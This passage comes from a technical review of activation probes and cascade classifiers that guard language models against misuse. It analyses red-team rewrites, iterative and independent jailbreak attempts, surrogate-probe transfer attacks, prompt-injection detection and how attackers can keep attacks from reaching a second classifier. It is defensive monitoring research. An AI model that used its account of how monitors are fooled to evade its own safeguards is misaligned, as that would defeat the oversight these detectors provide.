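| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 20.7% | 89 | 17–25% |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax aggregation | 8.1% | 23.0% | 99 | 19–27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 33.9% | 146 | 30–38% |
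| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 8.6% | 42.5% | 183 | 38–47% |

Each classifier's miss rate is at least twice as high on the rewrites as on the plain requests, and the selected probe's is almost five times as high. Even Pro, which wrote the rewrites, misses a third of them when used as a classifier.

The rolling probe with MultiMax aggregation does about as well as Flash and better than Pro, so the selected probe's poor result doesn't show that probes in general are worse than language models at this task. The rolling probe also flags almost twice as many short hard negatives as the selected probe, so it may catch more rewrites partly because it flags more security requests of all kinds. With the study's earlier error weights, it misses 53% of the rewrites. The two probes with the fewest misses on this set (3.9% and 14.2%) each flag at least 70% of benign multi-turn conversations about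 security.

Kramár and colleagues call this set "Adaptive Red Teaming", but Pro wrote each rewrite in a single step, and every classifier was tested on the same fixed prompts. The set therefore tests classifiers against new attacks more than adaptive ones. A real attacker would abandon the kinds of story the detector caught and write more of the kinds it missed, so the detector would probably miss more often over time.

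Some rewrites might also have lost their harmful meaning, and a classifier would be right not to flag those. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues used a language model to compare Gemini's answer to the rewrite with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. A rewrite passed only if its answer was at least as harmful as the answer to the original.

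It isn't clear how this check affected the test set, which apparently has one rewrite for each short attack in the test data. Either every rewrite passed, or the researchers replaced those that failed, or they kept some of them. If they kept many, the miss rates in the table are too high.

### Ten rounds or ten separate tries

Kramár and colleagues began with a more elaborate attack, modelled on Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model had several rounds to get a harmful request past the monitor. After each round, it received feedback on whether the attempt had evaded the monitor and whether the answer was harmful, and it could use this history to write the next attempt. The researchers ran the attack 20 times on each of 100 requests.

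To measure the value of the feedback, they compared this attacker with one that starts afresh every time. If M of N first attempts at a request succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in T independent tries is

P = 1 − (1 − M/N)^T

With M = 4, N = 20 and T = 10, this gives 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Across all 100 requests combined, independent tries did better than the iterative attack for every number of rounds above one.

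They don't explain why, but there are two likely reasons. First, independent tries are hard to beat. If a single try works 20% of the time, at least one of ten will work in 89% of cases, which leaves little room for improvement. Second, attempts in one continuing exchange tend to resemble each other. An attacker model that starts with a poor idea may spend its remaining rounds on variations of it, whereas a fresh start may produce a better one. Blandfort and Graham found that their attacker models often settled on a strategy within the first three rounds.

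Estimating each success rate from only 20 runs does not explain the result either, because on average it makes the formula underestimate the chance that at least one independent try succeeds. If the true success rate for a request is 5%, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed about 40% of the time. But there is a 36% chance that the first attempt fails in all 20 runs, and the formula then gives zero.

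The 89% applies to a single request with a 20% success rate on each try. The study's first-try success rate was also 20%, but that is an average across requests, so ten tries could break fewer than 89% of them. If half the requests had a success rate of 40% and the other half could never succeed, the average would still be 20%, but ten tries would break only about half of the requests.

The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, which they had also used to search for probe designs, to improve the attacker model's instructions. This raised the success rate of a single try from 20% to 26%. For a request with a 26% success rate, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 95% of the time.

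In some early runs, the search produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring counted a missing answer as a success. The researchers changed the scoring to count a missing answer as a failure.

Pro used the improved instructions to write the 431 rewrites. The set is adaptive in the limited sense that the search had tuned those instructions against a monitor. Kramár and colleagues don't name the monitor, so readers can't tell whether the rewrites put some classifiers in the table at a disadvantage.

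Even with the improved instructions, iteration did worse than independent tries. It did slightly better only when the attacker model was also shown a few successful and failed attacks from other runs, and the researchers judged the gain too small to justify the extra resources.

Attackers who can retry easily may therefore not need to learn anything from the detector. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting how often a user can retry after a flag. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite research arguing that doing so may be impossible. They see their probes as a supplement to measures that act on users.

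By contrast, Blandfort and Graham found that feedback helped GPT-5 raise a high-stakes probe's miss rate from 8% in the first batch to 64% in the second half of the rounds.

Both results can be true because the attackers had different tasks. GPT-5 didn't have to get a harmful answer and could invent any conversation that a judge would consider high-stakes, so once it found a type that the probe missed, it could write more like it. The attacker in the Gemini study had to convey one particular request and get a harmful answer to it, so it had less freedom to reuse what worked. The attacker's ability also matters. Three other models in Blandfort and Graham's test gained less from feedback than GPT-5 did, and one gained nothing.

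### Anthropic's live red teaming

Anthropic paid people to attack its guarded models. Participants were given a model and eight questions about CBRN weapons, and looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. A language model graded each answer against a list of key information, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

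Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as a method that reaches this standard on more than five of the eight questions. They tested four systems, and only the last contains a probe.

| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
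| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
| Production system with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

The intervals treat vulnerabilities as rare, independent events that follow a Poisson distribution. If a campaign would produce λ vulnerabilities on average, the chance of finding none is e^(−λ) and the chance of finding exactly one is λe^(−λ). For the production system, which had one vulnerability, the upper limit is the value of λ at which finding one or fewer has a probability of 2.5%:

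e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57

The lower limit is the value at which finding one or more has a probability of 2.5%:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025

Dividing both limits by 198,000 queries gives a range from about 0.1 to 28 vulnerabilities per million.

All four intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. The oldest system and the production system, which is the newest, had 14 vulnerabilities between them. The production system had 1 of these and received 22% of the two systems' queries. If the two were equally robust, the production system would have one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time. The evidence for a difference between the oldest system and the single exchange classifier is even weaker. If those two were equally robust, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of their 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that exchange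 classifiers are substantially more robust, but these counts alone aren't enough to establish that.

Combining the three newer systems gives slightly stronger, though still modest, evidence that they improved on the oldest one. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 4% of the time. The comparison doesn't show which change helped.

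These calculations understate the uncertainty because the queries are not independent. One person may submit thousands of variations on the same idea. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and submitted about 114 queries per hour, so they probably automated much of the work. The number of queries is therefore only a rough measure of human effort.

Anthropic also changed the test between campaigns. For the last two systems, it replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward, and gave participants sample questions with the lists used for grading. It also shifted rewards towards methods that worked on more questions. Some of these changes would help participants find serious vulnerabilities, but the new questions might have been harder. The guarded models differed too. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison between the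 two oldest systems much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

Discovery times have similar problems. Participants found four methods that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found one such method for the single-exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none for the two newest systems. The production system's only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which the paper notes is longer than the first discovery took on any other system. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will tend to be quicker than a single discovery, even if all are equally hard to make.

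A bounty programme can also miss attacks. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two exchange classifiers, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of a known universal jailbreak for the production system is therefore encouraging but doesn't show that none exists.

These results provide little evidence of how well a probe would do alone, because even the production system pairs its probe with a second classifier. The paper's evidence on the probe alone comes from replayed attacks. But live testing revealed weaknesses that replaying old exchanges could easily miss, including bugs in the surrounding software that worked as jailbreaks.

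### Making the detector harder to copy

No-box attackers can exploit the fact that probes trained in similar ways make similar decisions. Aremu and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B with AutoDAN, an automated attack that repeatedly alters and recombines prompts. They had AutoDAN favour prompts that evaded a surrogate probe, then used those prompts against a separately trained probe. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the second probe missed 93% of the attacks that drew harmful answers, compared with 75% when AutoDAN ran without the surrogate.

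Their defence, activation watermarking, uses a secret key to generate a random direction w in the activations of each chosen layer. The provider fine-tunes the model so that its activations move towards w when it gives a harmful answer and away from w when it gives a benign one. A penalty during fine-tuning keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original model.

For each token t in an answer, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the activation h and the secret direction at each layer, and adds up the results:

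cₜ = Σ (h·w) / (‖h‖ ‖w‖)

It then averages cₜ over the answer, giving later tokens more weight, and flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so there is no particular reason to expect a prompt that evades a detector with one key to evade a detector with another.

The table shows the share of harmful answers that each detector missed at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

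| Detector | Ordinary AutoDAN | AutoDAN with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

The watermark looks far better than the ordinary probe when the attacker uses a surrogate, but the 37% evasion rate probably overstates the protection. The ordinary attack, which ignores the detector, evaded the watermark 68% of the time, so an attacker who could choose would use that one. Aremu and colleagues explain the fall from 68% to 37% by saying that evading one key does not transfer to another. That explains why practising on a surrogate doesn't help, but not why it would make the attack worse.

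Comparing the best attack on each detector is fairer, and gives rates of 93% for the probe and 68% for the watermark. This is still approximate, because the rates count only attacks that produced harmful answers, and the two versions of AutoDAN may differ in how often they did so.

The table also can't show whether probes are easier to fool than text classifiers, because the attacker practised on a smaller Qwen3Guard model rather than on the text classifiers themselves. Both text classifiers are publicly available, so a real attacker could practise on an exact copy, and any prompt that fooled the copy would also fool the original.

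Aremu and colleagues also tested an attacker who practised on detectors with four different keys at once. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts drew a harmful answer and evaded all four detectors. Of those 16, 6 (37.5%) also evaded a detector with a fifth key, about the same rate as after practice with one key. But with so few prompts, the 95% interval runs from 18% to 61%, so practising on several keys might still help the attacker.

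Unlike an ordinary probe, the watermark requires changing the guarded model. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks changed by +0.1 to −2.2 percentage points, with the largest loss on a programming test. The method is most useful when attackers can obtain the base model or a close substitute. Even without the watermark, attackers who can't read Gemini's or Claude's activations would find it harder to build a good surrogate for those models' probes.

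The tests also assume that the attacker never learns the real detector's decisions, and Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query it. If a service uses a watermark detector to block answers, its users can see which attempts get through, so the published results don't show how well the secret key protects the detector in that setting.

### Probes that read the start of an answer

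A response-time probe reads the activations of the first few tokens of an answer and can stop the rest. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* proposed this as a defence against prefilling, an attack in which the user writes the beginning of the model's answer. The paper first reported mixed results against adaptive attackers, with differences between models. Its author later found errors in the evaluation code and said the experiments do not support the paper's empirical results, so those results are not evidence for or against response-time probes.

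The correction leaves the paper's theoretical argument in place. Suppose a defence intervenes only if the similarity between an activation h and a set of benign activations R falls below a threshold τ:

similarity(h, R) < τ

An attacker who gets a harmful answer while keeping the similarity at or above τ evades the defence. Rechecking at every token doesn't help if the activations stay in the benign range throughout.

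This is almost true by definition, and the same reasoning applies to any probe with a threshold, including one that reads the answer. The value of the defence depends on how hard it is to find inputs that keep the activations in that range, which the argument doesn't show. A developer could measure this difficulty by letting attackers see whether the probe stopped each answer, and counting an attack as successful if any harmful details appeared before the stop.

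## Training on more varied data

A developer whose probe fails on some kind of text can add more examples of that text to the training data. How much this helps depends on what the probe learned from the original data.

### What a probe learns from narrow data

Training favours any feature that separates the harmful texts from the harmless ones, even if it has nothing to do with harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in probes for malicious inputs. According to David and Fomin's summary, the probes scored above 98% on familiar kinds of data but failed on unfamiliar data because they had learned trigger words and typical ways of phrasing instructions. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports that the study also found classifiers based on short sequences of words to be competitive with the probes.

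An invented activation with two numbers shows how this can happen. The first number reflects how closely a text concerns a dangerous topic, and the second whether the user asks for something harmful. Suppose the harmful training texts average (3, 1), while the harmless ones, all about everyday topics, average (0, 0). One simple kind of probe uses the difference between these averages, (3, 1), as its weights. A typical harmful text then scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, and a typical harmless one scores 0. But a legitimate question about the dangerous topic, with the activation (3, 0), scores 9, so any threshold below 9 blocks it.

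If the harmless training texts had covered the same topics as the harmful ones, they would have averaged (3, 0) and the weights would have been (0, 1). The legitimate question would then have scored 0 and the harmful request 1. Using ten times as many texts about everyday topics would not have had this effect, because the topics of the harmful texts would still have appeared only in harmful texts.

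### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz tested whether real probes make this mistake. He fitted a probe to each of five open models, using only 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. For each request, he took the highest value of every activation number across the tokens, which gives a vector z. The probe's weights are the difference between the average harmful and harmless vectors, scaled to length 1:

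v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

s = v·z

Schwarz used another 100 requests from each collection to choose the layer and the threshold, setting the threshold at the fifth percentile of the harmful requests' scores so that the probe would catch about 95% of such requests.

He then applied the unchanged probes to 70 pairs of requests. Each pair has one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic, phrased similarly. For example, one person might want to adapt malware for an attack, while another wants to analyse it after a break-in. A language model drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair himself.

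| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, same-topic pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

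The broad test compares 320 other AdvBench requests with 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too readily. Every probe ranks the AdvBench requests above the harmless prompts almost perfectly and blocks at most 3 of the 250 harmless prompts. On the same-topic pairs, the same probes at the same thresholds block 69% to 99% of the harmless requests. A developer who checked false alarms only on XSTest would have missed this problem.

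The probes still score the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But an operator has to use one threshold for all topics. If the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 in one pair and 3 and 2 in another, any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 3 also blocks the harmless one at 4.

Choosing a new threshold does not solve the problem. When Schwarz set thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. He also trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on the same data. These blocked no more than 21% of the harmless partners but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. Logistic regression ranked the requests somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.89, so part of the original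 failure came from the crude fitting method.

Most of the failure seems to come from the training data. Schwarz trained two text classifiers on the same 200 requests, one counting words and the other counting short strings of characters. They scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs. Vocabulary alone can separate AdvBench from ordinary requests, so a high score on that task is weak evidence that a classifier recognises harmful intent.

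The results held on three further sets totalling 380 pairs. AUROC was 0.17 to 0.34 lower than on the broad test, and at the original thresholds the probes blocked between 47% and 100% of the harmless requests. Schwarz had defined an "Entanglement Wall" in advance. His criteria included a fall in AUROC of more than 0.10 and an average error above 20% after resetting the threshold, with confidence intervals that exclude smaller values. Three of the five probes met all his criteria, and the two Qwen probes gave mixed results.

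The pairs are artificial, and no second person checked the labels. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels, and removing the pairs with disputed labels changed the AUROC by at most about 0.02. But the judge rated the phrasing as similar in only 72% of pairs, so the two members of a pair may differ in more than the action the user requests. The training set is also much smaller and cruder than a production one. The selected Gemini probe wrongly flags 6.7% of short hard negatives, a far smaller share than these probes block, although the two tests use different requests and thresholds.

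### Training on matched examples

Training on the pairs themselves largely restored the probes' ability to tell the two members of a pair apart. On the three models Schwarz tested this way, probes trained on some of the 70 pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on the others, and the average of the miss and false-alarm rates fell to between 4% and 11%. Probes trained on these pairs also scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two further sets of 120 and 217 pairs. The activations therefore contain information that separates the members of a pair, but probes trained on the broad data had not learned to use it.

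This does not show that the new probes recognise intent. With the same matched training, the word-counting classifier reached 0.955 on the 70 pairs, and adding the probes' predictions to a text-only classifier did not measurably improve it. Requests drafted by a language model may contain small differences in wording that give away the label. Schwarz also changed where and how the probes read the activations, so the two experiments differ in more than their training labels.

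A varied collection without matched pairs helped too. Schwarz assembled 4,082 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories that shared no text with the test pairs. Two methods fitted to this collection also accounted for how activations vary within the harmful and harmless groups. With thresholds set on the collection, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets of pairs, they blocked fewer harmless requests, 5% to 14%, but caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful ones.

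This is a large improvement on the first probes, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from variety. The new probes were also fitted on 3,008 requests, about 15 times as many as in the original training set, and the fitting method and text formatting changed too. The remaining errors are still too high for automatic blocking. The methods had blocked only 1 of 479 harmless requests in the collection itself, so even a varied collection gave a poor estimate of false alarms on the pairs.

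There is also a limit to what any training text can teach. Schwarz writes the correct label H as a function of the text T, the user's intent I and the context C, which includes the user's role and authorisation:

H = h(T, I, C)

A probe on the request uses only T, so no amount of matched data can train it to distinguish a hired tester from a criminal who sends the same message. Matched examples can help when the wording differs, as it does in all of Schwarz's pairs.

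### Long texts in the Gemini probes' training

Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and training on diverse distributions. Their most direct evidence on training data comes from an attention probe trained on long texts as well as the usual data. The table compares it with two probes trained without long texts, one with the same architecture and the other the selected rolling attention probe.

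| Error | Attention, no long texts | Attention, long texts added | Rolling attention, no long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short traffic | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, ordinary long traffic | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| False alarms, short hard negatives | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| False alarms, multi-turn hard negatives | 3.3% | 4.9% | 11.5% |
| Misses, short attacks | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
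| Misses, long attacks | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Misses, multi-turn attacks | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| Misses, jailbreak templates | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Misses, red-team rewrites | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% |
| Weighted error | 3.53% | 2.38% | 2.64% |

Adding long texts to the training data almost eliminated misses on long attacks. This is the least surprising result, because the training data now included long inputs. Misses also fell by 6.6 points on multi-turn attacks and 7.9 points on red-team rewrites. These drops are more interesting because Kramár and colleagues did not add either kind along with the long texts.

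Some of this probably comes from a different trade-off between misses and false alarms. The probe trained on long texts flags twice as much ordinary short traffic and raises false alarms on long traffic, where the original raised none. But the trade-off can't explain everything, because misses on short attacks and false alarms on short hard negatives both fell. On multi-turn conversations, the average of the two error rates fell only from 19.6% to 17.1%, a difference well within the uncertainty of such a small test.

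The benefit was concentrated in long attacks. The fall in long-attack misses would by itself have lowered the weighted error by 1.5 percentage points, but the error fell by only 1.15. The other eight test sets together therefore raised the error slightly, mainly because of the extra false alarms on ordinary traffic.

The rolling attention probe gets most of the same benefit without any long training texts. Its false-alarm rates on ordinary traffic are almost identical to those of the attention probe trained on long texts, which makes the two easier to compare. It misses slightly more long attacks and noticeably more rewrites, but fewer multi-turn attacks and templates. For long texts, a better architecture and better data seem to be alternatives. Showing that both are necessary would also require training a rolling attention probe on long texts, which Kramár and colleagues don't report doing.

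The long-text probe may also have been tested on slightly different data from the other probes. One of the researchers trained it in a separate experiment, and some of its percentages don't match the other probes' test sets. For example, a miss rate of 1.34% would mean missing 3.1 of the 231 long attacks. Such a difference matters little for a fall from 88% to 1% but could affect the smaller changes.

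Training on long texts took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. For a text of a million tokens, the activations from a single layer of Gemma 3 27B would take up almost 11 gigabytes, at 5,376 numbers per token and two bytes per number. Kramár and colleagues could not fit a dataset of such activations in their processors' memory, so they had to build a system that loaded it in pieces. A developer comparing many designs, as in the AlphaEvolve search, would need the extra resources for each one.

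### What the Gemini study leaves untested

The Gemini study gives no comparable evidence about multi-turn training data. Its published training mixture has 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short texts and the 41 multi-turn attacks (1.3% of the total). Kramár and colleagues reduced the number of multi-turn examples to balance the mixture, but they don't report results with more of them or with none. They ran the AlphaEvolve search without multi-turn data and retrained the resulting designs with it, but published only the results after retraining.

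It is therefore unclear whether more examples would lower the 26% miss rate on multi-turn attacks, or whether the activations don't represent the intent clearly enough for more examples to help. A developer could test this by training the same probe with 0, 41 and several hundred multi-turn attacks, each time with an equal number of benign conversations, and measuring the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

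Without the benign conversations, all the multi-turn training texts would be attacks, and a probe could learn to treat several turns as a sign of an attack. The Gemini results show little evidence of this, since the ordinary attention probe flags 3.3% of multi-turn hard negatives compared with 10.1% of short ones. But the published mixture contains no hard negatives, so readers can't tell how much such examples helped.

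### Matched negatives against prompt injection

Kale and Vishwanath provide a much cleaner test of training data, though on a different problem. They studied probes that detect prompt injections in the material a software agent reads. Such probes are usually trained on conversations that contain an attack. The moment just after the agent reads the injected text is labeled positive, and every other moment is labeled negative.

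A classifier can do well on this data without detecting the injection. Kale and Vishwanath built one from seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Injections arrive at predictable moments in these simulated tasks and usually make the text longer. When Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the injection, the classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

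They then added two kinds of harmless examples to the training data. A "clean twin" is the matching moment from an attack-free conversation, and a look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also added attacks without the special formatting, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. With the same kind of classifier and a threshold of 0.5, false alarms on clean twins fell from 41–80% to 4–27% across six open models, and those on look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16%.

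Adding one kind of example at a time shows which data made the difference. The table gives the median share of harmless cases that the probes flagged.

| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
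| With clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

The second and third rows add the same number of clean examples. Examples from other positions lowered false alarms on clean twins by 12 points, while matched examples lowered them by 35. Each kind of matched example mainly corrected the shortcut it was designed to correct. The last column is the best evidence of wider learning because no probe was trained on the instructions it covers, which are meant for a human reader (for example, a reminder to bring a laptop to a meeting).

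The improvement goes beyond lower scores. When Kale and Vishwanath set each threshold to flag 1% of normal material from the training applications, the probe trained on matched data flagged 2% of look-alikes, compared with 44% for the same probe trained on standard data. The probe trained on matched data also caught slightly more of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent, 95% compared with 91%.

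Those results come from applications that also appeared in training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low at the default threshold, but the probe caught only 58% of unformatted attacks when trained on matched data, compared with 89% when trained on standard data. For successful attacks, matched data raised detection from 69% to 82% with a threshold from the training applications, but lowered it from 82% to 74% with one set on the new application's own traffic. A developer who added matched negatives and checked only false alarms would miss these drops in detection.

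### How far this carries to user misuse

For prompt injection, a developer can make a clean twin automatically by removing the injected text, because the user's legitimate task remains. With misuse, the user's own request is the harmful part, and removing it leaves nothing to compare. Someone has to write a legitimate but otherwise similar request, then decide whether it really is legitimate.

An expert could keep the early messages of a multi-turn attack and replace only the last ones, so that the conversation ends with a defensive question. The two versions would have the same topic and opening and nearly the same length, so a probe would have to tell them apart by what the user finally asks for. This should work for attacks that become explicit, like those in the Gemini test, but not for attacks in which the user never states their purpose.

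For jailbreaks, the equivalent of a look-alike is a benign request in a jailbreak template, and Kale and Vishwanath's results suggest that a developer should make these for every template. Their training look-alikes all used one attack format. The probe flagged a median of 49% of harmless notices in two other formats, compared with 11% in the format it had trained on. With standard training data it had flagged 92%, so the benefit only partly carried over to the other formats.

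Matched negatives can also improve a detector that doesn't use activations. A word-counting classifier flagged 81% of look-alikes after standard training and 4% after matched training. Developers who compare a probe with a text classifier should therefore give both the same training data, or they may attribute an improvement to the architecture when it came from the data.

### Variety and volume

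Adding more training data of the same kind can soon stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's probe did no better with all of its training data than with about a quarter of it, though this result doesn't show what new kinds of data would do. Schwarz's probes scored almost perfectly on the broad test after training on 200 requests, so more requests of that kind could hardly improve the score.

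More varied training data doesn't always help. Kale and Vishwanath trained their probes on three applications instead of two and tested them on an application left out of training. The AUROC for distinguishing attacks from their clean counterparts changed by at most 0.04, and for most models it fell slightly. Adding an application brings new tools and tasks, but attacks in the training data may still correlate with some irrelevant feature.

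Developers often use synthetic data to fill such gaps, because real attacks are scarce and real conversations are private. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic data to recognise conversations with potentially serious consequences. On unfamiliar data, their probes caught 43% of such conversations with a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with about 55% for their best language-model monitor, according to David and Fomin. Synthetic data can produce probes that are useful beyond their training data, but these probes still missed more than half the cases at that strict threshold.

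A developer can sometimes improve a probe's performance on new sources without adding data. David and Fomin found that, on Gemma 4 12B, the activation direction separating malicious from benign prompts differed considerably between datasets. A probe tested on a source left out of training had an AUROC of 0.74. When they added their classification instruction after the prompt, the directions became more alike and the AUROC rose to 0.93. On Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was already 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction, so a developer should check how well training transfers between sources before paying for more data.

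### Adding data and testing the result

Before adding training data, the developer should find out which kind of text causes the errors by measuring error rates separately for each source, format and length and reading a sample of the mistakes. More data may be unnecessary if a new threshold corrects the errors, or if they occur only in long texts and a different aggregation rule would fix them.

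Otherwise, the developer can collect attacks of the kind the classifier fails on and write a benign counterpart for each. Each counterpart should match its attack in topic, format, length and number of turns, but differ in what the user asks for. Both members of a pair must go into the same split to avoid leakage.

Before training the probe, it is worth checking whether simpler classifiers can already tell the harmful new examples from the legitimate ones, with one classifier using only the length and number of turns and another using only the words. If the length classifier does well, the pairs are badly matched. A good score from the word classifier is harder to interpret, because legitimate and harmful requests should differ in some of their words. But if it scores as high as the probe, the developer has no evidence that the probe has learned anything beyond word choice.

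The developer should then train two new versions of the probe, one with the matched examples and one with the same number of extra examples of the old kinds. If both improve equally, the benefit came from the amount of added data. The developer should set each version's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, so that a gain from a lower threshold isn't mistaken for learning. The older tests should also be repeated, because adding data can make other results worse, as the long texts did for jailbreak templates.

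The final test should use attacks and benign requests from a source not used for the new training data, preferably written by different people. If the developer uses the results to decide what training data to add, the next version will need to be tested on data from another new source.

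## Sending uncertain cases to a second classifier

Even with better training data, a probe will give some harmful and harmless texts almost the same score. A more capable classifier might tell them apart, but running it on every request takes a lot of compute. A cascade runs the probe on every request and sends only selected cases to the more capable classifier.

### Two thresholds instead of one

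Kramár and colleagues use a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂. If the probe gives a text the score s, the cascade

- passes the text if s ≤ τ₁
- asks a language model for a verdict if τ₁ < s < τ₂
- flags the text if s ≥ τ₂

With τ₁ = −1 and τ₂ = 2, a text that scores −3 passes and one that scores 4 is flagged. A text that scores 0.5 goes to the language model, whose classification is final.

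If the cascade sends a share f of all texts to the language model, the average cost per text is

C = C_probe + f × C_model

The probe takes almost no compute, so the total compute depends mainly on f, the fraction of texts sent to the language model. Widening the band between the thresholds raises f but doesn't always reduce the error, because the language model also misclassifies some texts. Beyond a certain width, the band includes texts that the probe would have classified more accurately than the language model.

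The simplest way to set the band is to centre it on the probe's usual threshold. Kramár and colleagues also describe a better method that sets each end separately. It starts by sending every text to the language model, then returns the texts with the highest and lowest scores to the probe in steps. Each step returns texts from whichever end adds the least error per language-model call avoided.

For some budgets, the best policy switches at random between two pairs of thresholds. An attacker can exploit this by resubmitting a request until the more lenient pair applies. Kramár and colleagues show that the policy with the lowest error never needs this randomness.

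### What the cascade added in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe (2.64%) or Flash (2.04%) alone. They estimate that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If each case sent to Flash costs as much as an average Flash call, sending 8% of cases would cost about one-twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, while one-fiftieth of that cost would cover only 2%. An appendix gives about 3% for the same operating point. The one-fiftieth may refer to a cheaper setting that already beats Flash, or the cases sent to Flash may be shorter than average. By any of these figures, the cascade is far cheaper than Flash alone.

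The evidence that the cascade is also more accurate is weaker, because the error bars overlap. The researchers also plotted results for different thresholds on the test data, which can make the best setting look better than it is. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter, although a cascade has two thresholds.

The error bars themselves rest on a rough approximation:

cascade error ≈ (1 − f) × probe error + f × Flash error

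With f = 8%, this gives 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%, the expected error if the cascade sent cases to Flash at random. This estimate can never be lower than Flash's own error. A real cascade can do better because it sends Flash the cases where the probe is most likely to be wrong.

The value of f will probably also be different in deployment, because more than a third of the test prompts are attacks, according to the appendix's counts, while real traffic contains very few.

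### Attacks that never reach the second classifier

A cascade sends a conversation to the language model only when the probe's score is uncertain, so it can't correct a miss that the probe scored as clearly harmless. Attackers who learn to lower the probe's scores far enough can therefore keep their attacks from reaching the language model, which may also miss some of the attacks it does receive.

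| | Before attackers adapt | After attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Probe flags the attack | 60 | 30 |
| Probe sends it to the language model | 30 | 30 |
| Probe passes it as benign | 10 | 40 |
| Language model misses it | 6 | 6 |
| Total misses | 16 | 46 |
| Total misses with a perfect language model | 10 | 40 |

The language model works equally well in both cases, but the cascade's misses almost triple. Even with a perfect language model, the cascade would miss 40 attacks, because the language model never receives them. In their earlier study, Cunningham and colleagues warned that even a slightly weaker first classifier could give attackers a significant advantage if it is easier to fool.

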